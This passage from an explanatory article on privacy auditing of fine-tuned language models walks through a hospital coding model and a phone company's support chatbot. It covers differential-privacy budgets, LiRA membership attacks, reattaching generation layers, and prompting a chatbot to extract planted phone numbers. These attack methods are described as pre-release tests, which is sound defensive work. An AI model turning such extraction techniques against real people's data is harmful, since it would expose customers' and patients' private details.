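which is 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$. To guarantee an advantage of at most 0.10, the hospital would need $\varepsilon = 0.2$. That may be affordable. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), GPT-2's perplexity on clinical notes was 26.6 at $\varepsilon = 6.37$ and 33.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.22$. But perplexity doesn't show whether the model still assigns rare codes correctly.

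With a larger $\varepsilon$, the hospital has to rely on tests. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong membership attack on adapters trained at $\varepsilon = 8$ had an average AUC of 0.71 when the data resembled the model's pre-training data and 0.64 when they did not. An attacker who had only the public base model for comparison got 0.51 to 0.52. Some of the apparent leakage in the higher figures probably comes from the way the test was set up, because many of the values reported at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ exceed the maximum AUC of about 0.53 that the guarantee permits.

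The hospital should run three tests before release:

- **Membership.** It attacks the finished coder with LiRA, using masked notes from patients in the training data and from a random set of patients whom it excluded.
- **Performance.** It trains a matched coder without DP-SGD and compares the two for each important code. *PrivMedChat* found that differentially private models leaned towards the most common answer, which in a coder would hurt rare diagnoses.
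- **Extraction.** If it built the coder from a language model, someone with the file could reattach the public model's text-generating layer. The hospital should try this and search the output for patients' names.

*LLM-CEG* (2026), an auditing framework, accepts a model if the attacker's advantage is at most 0.10. In its experiment, an ordinary model failed with an advantage of 0.358, while three differentially private models passed. The hospital could adopt this limit, but it isn't enough by itself, because an attack that identifies 10% of the patients in the training data with certainty, and nobody else, also has an advantage of 0.10. The hospital could also require that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identify no more than 0.5% of the patients in the training data. Measuring this takes about 10,000 patients excluded from training, since even that many would produce only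 about ten false positives.

The hospital does not release the coder if the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds either limit, if any real patient's name is recovered, or if an important code loses more accuracy than the hospital agreed to accept. It could then retrain the coder with a smaller $\varepsilon$ or keep it for its own use.

### A firm fine-tuning a support chatbot

If a phone company fine-tunes a chatbot on old customer chats, the serious risk is extraction, because any customer can prompt the chatbot until it produces someone else's address or phone number. Membership inference matters much less, because having once contacted a phone company is rarely sensitive.

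The firm deletes card numbers and passwords, which the chatbot never needs. It replaces names, addresses and account numbers with surrogates that change from chat to chat but stay the same within each chat, so that the model can learn to copy them. The firm then removes duplicates and near-duplicates, and starts training from a public model rather than last year's chatbot, which was trained on raw chats.

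DP-SGD is a less obvious choice here because it can reduce accuracy, and the chatbot has to get facts about products right. The firm can avoid some of this loss by giving the chatbot the relevant help pages with each question, so that it doesn't have to learn those facts in training. If masking proves insufficient, the firm should protect all of a customer's chats together, an approach that Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* explores. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma, as a tool for fine-tuning on company data.

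To test the whole process, the firm invents 300 customers with random phone numbers and adds them to the chats before masking. It adds another 300 after masking to imitate values that the detector missed. It should repeat this second group as often as real missed values recur in a hand-checked sample, since a misspelt name in an email signature may survive in every chat from that customer.

After training, the firm prompts the model with real chat openings, samples many replies to each, and searches them for every planted number and every value in its customer database. To see which answers the chatbot could have guessed, it runs the same prompts on the public model and compares the results with those for customers it left out of training. Membership or exposure scores can't replace this test. When Noor and colleagues used such scores to predict which planted values would appear in the replies,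 the pooled AUC was between 0.54 and 0.69.

If none of the 300 numbers added after masking is extracted, the true extraction rate for missed values is probably below 1%. If the detector misses 3% of phone numbers, up to 0.03% of all customers' numbers could be at risk, or 30 in a database of 100,000. If that is too many, the firm needs to plant more numbers to get a tighter estimate, or improve the detector.

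The firm should not release the chatbot if it produces any planted number, or a real customer's details that could not have come from the prompt or the public model. It should also delay release if too many replies contain the wrong name or a stray placeholder. An output filter that blocks phone numbers found in neither the current conversation nor the firm's own directory adds useful protection, but the firm should run the extraction test with the filter off. If a number leaks, the firm should find out why the detector missed it, mask all values of that kind, and retrain from the public model.
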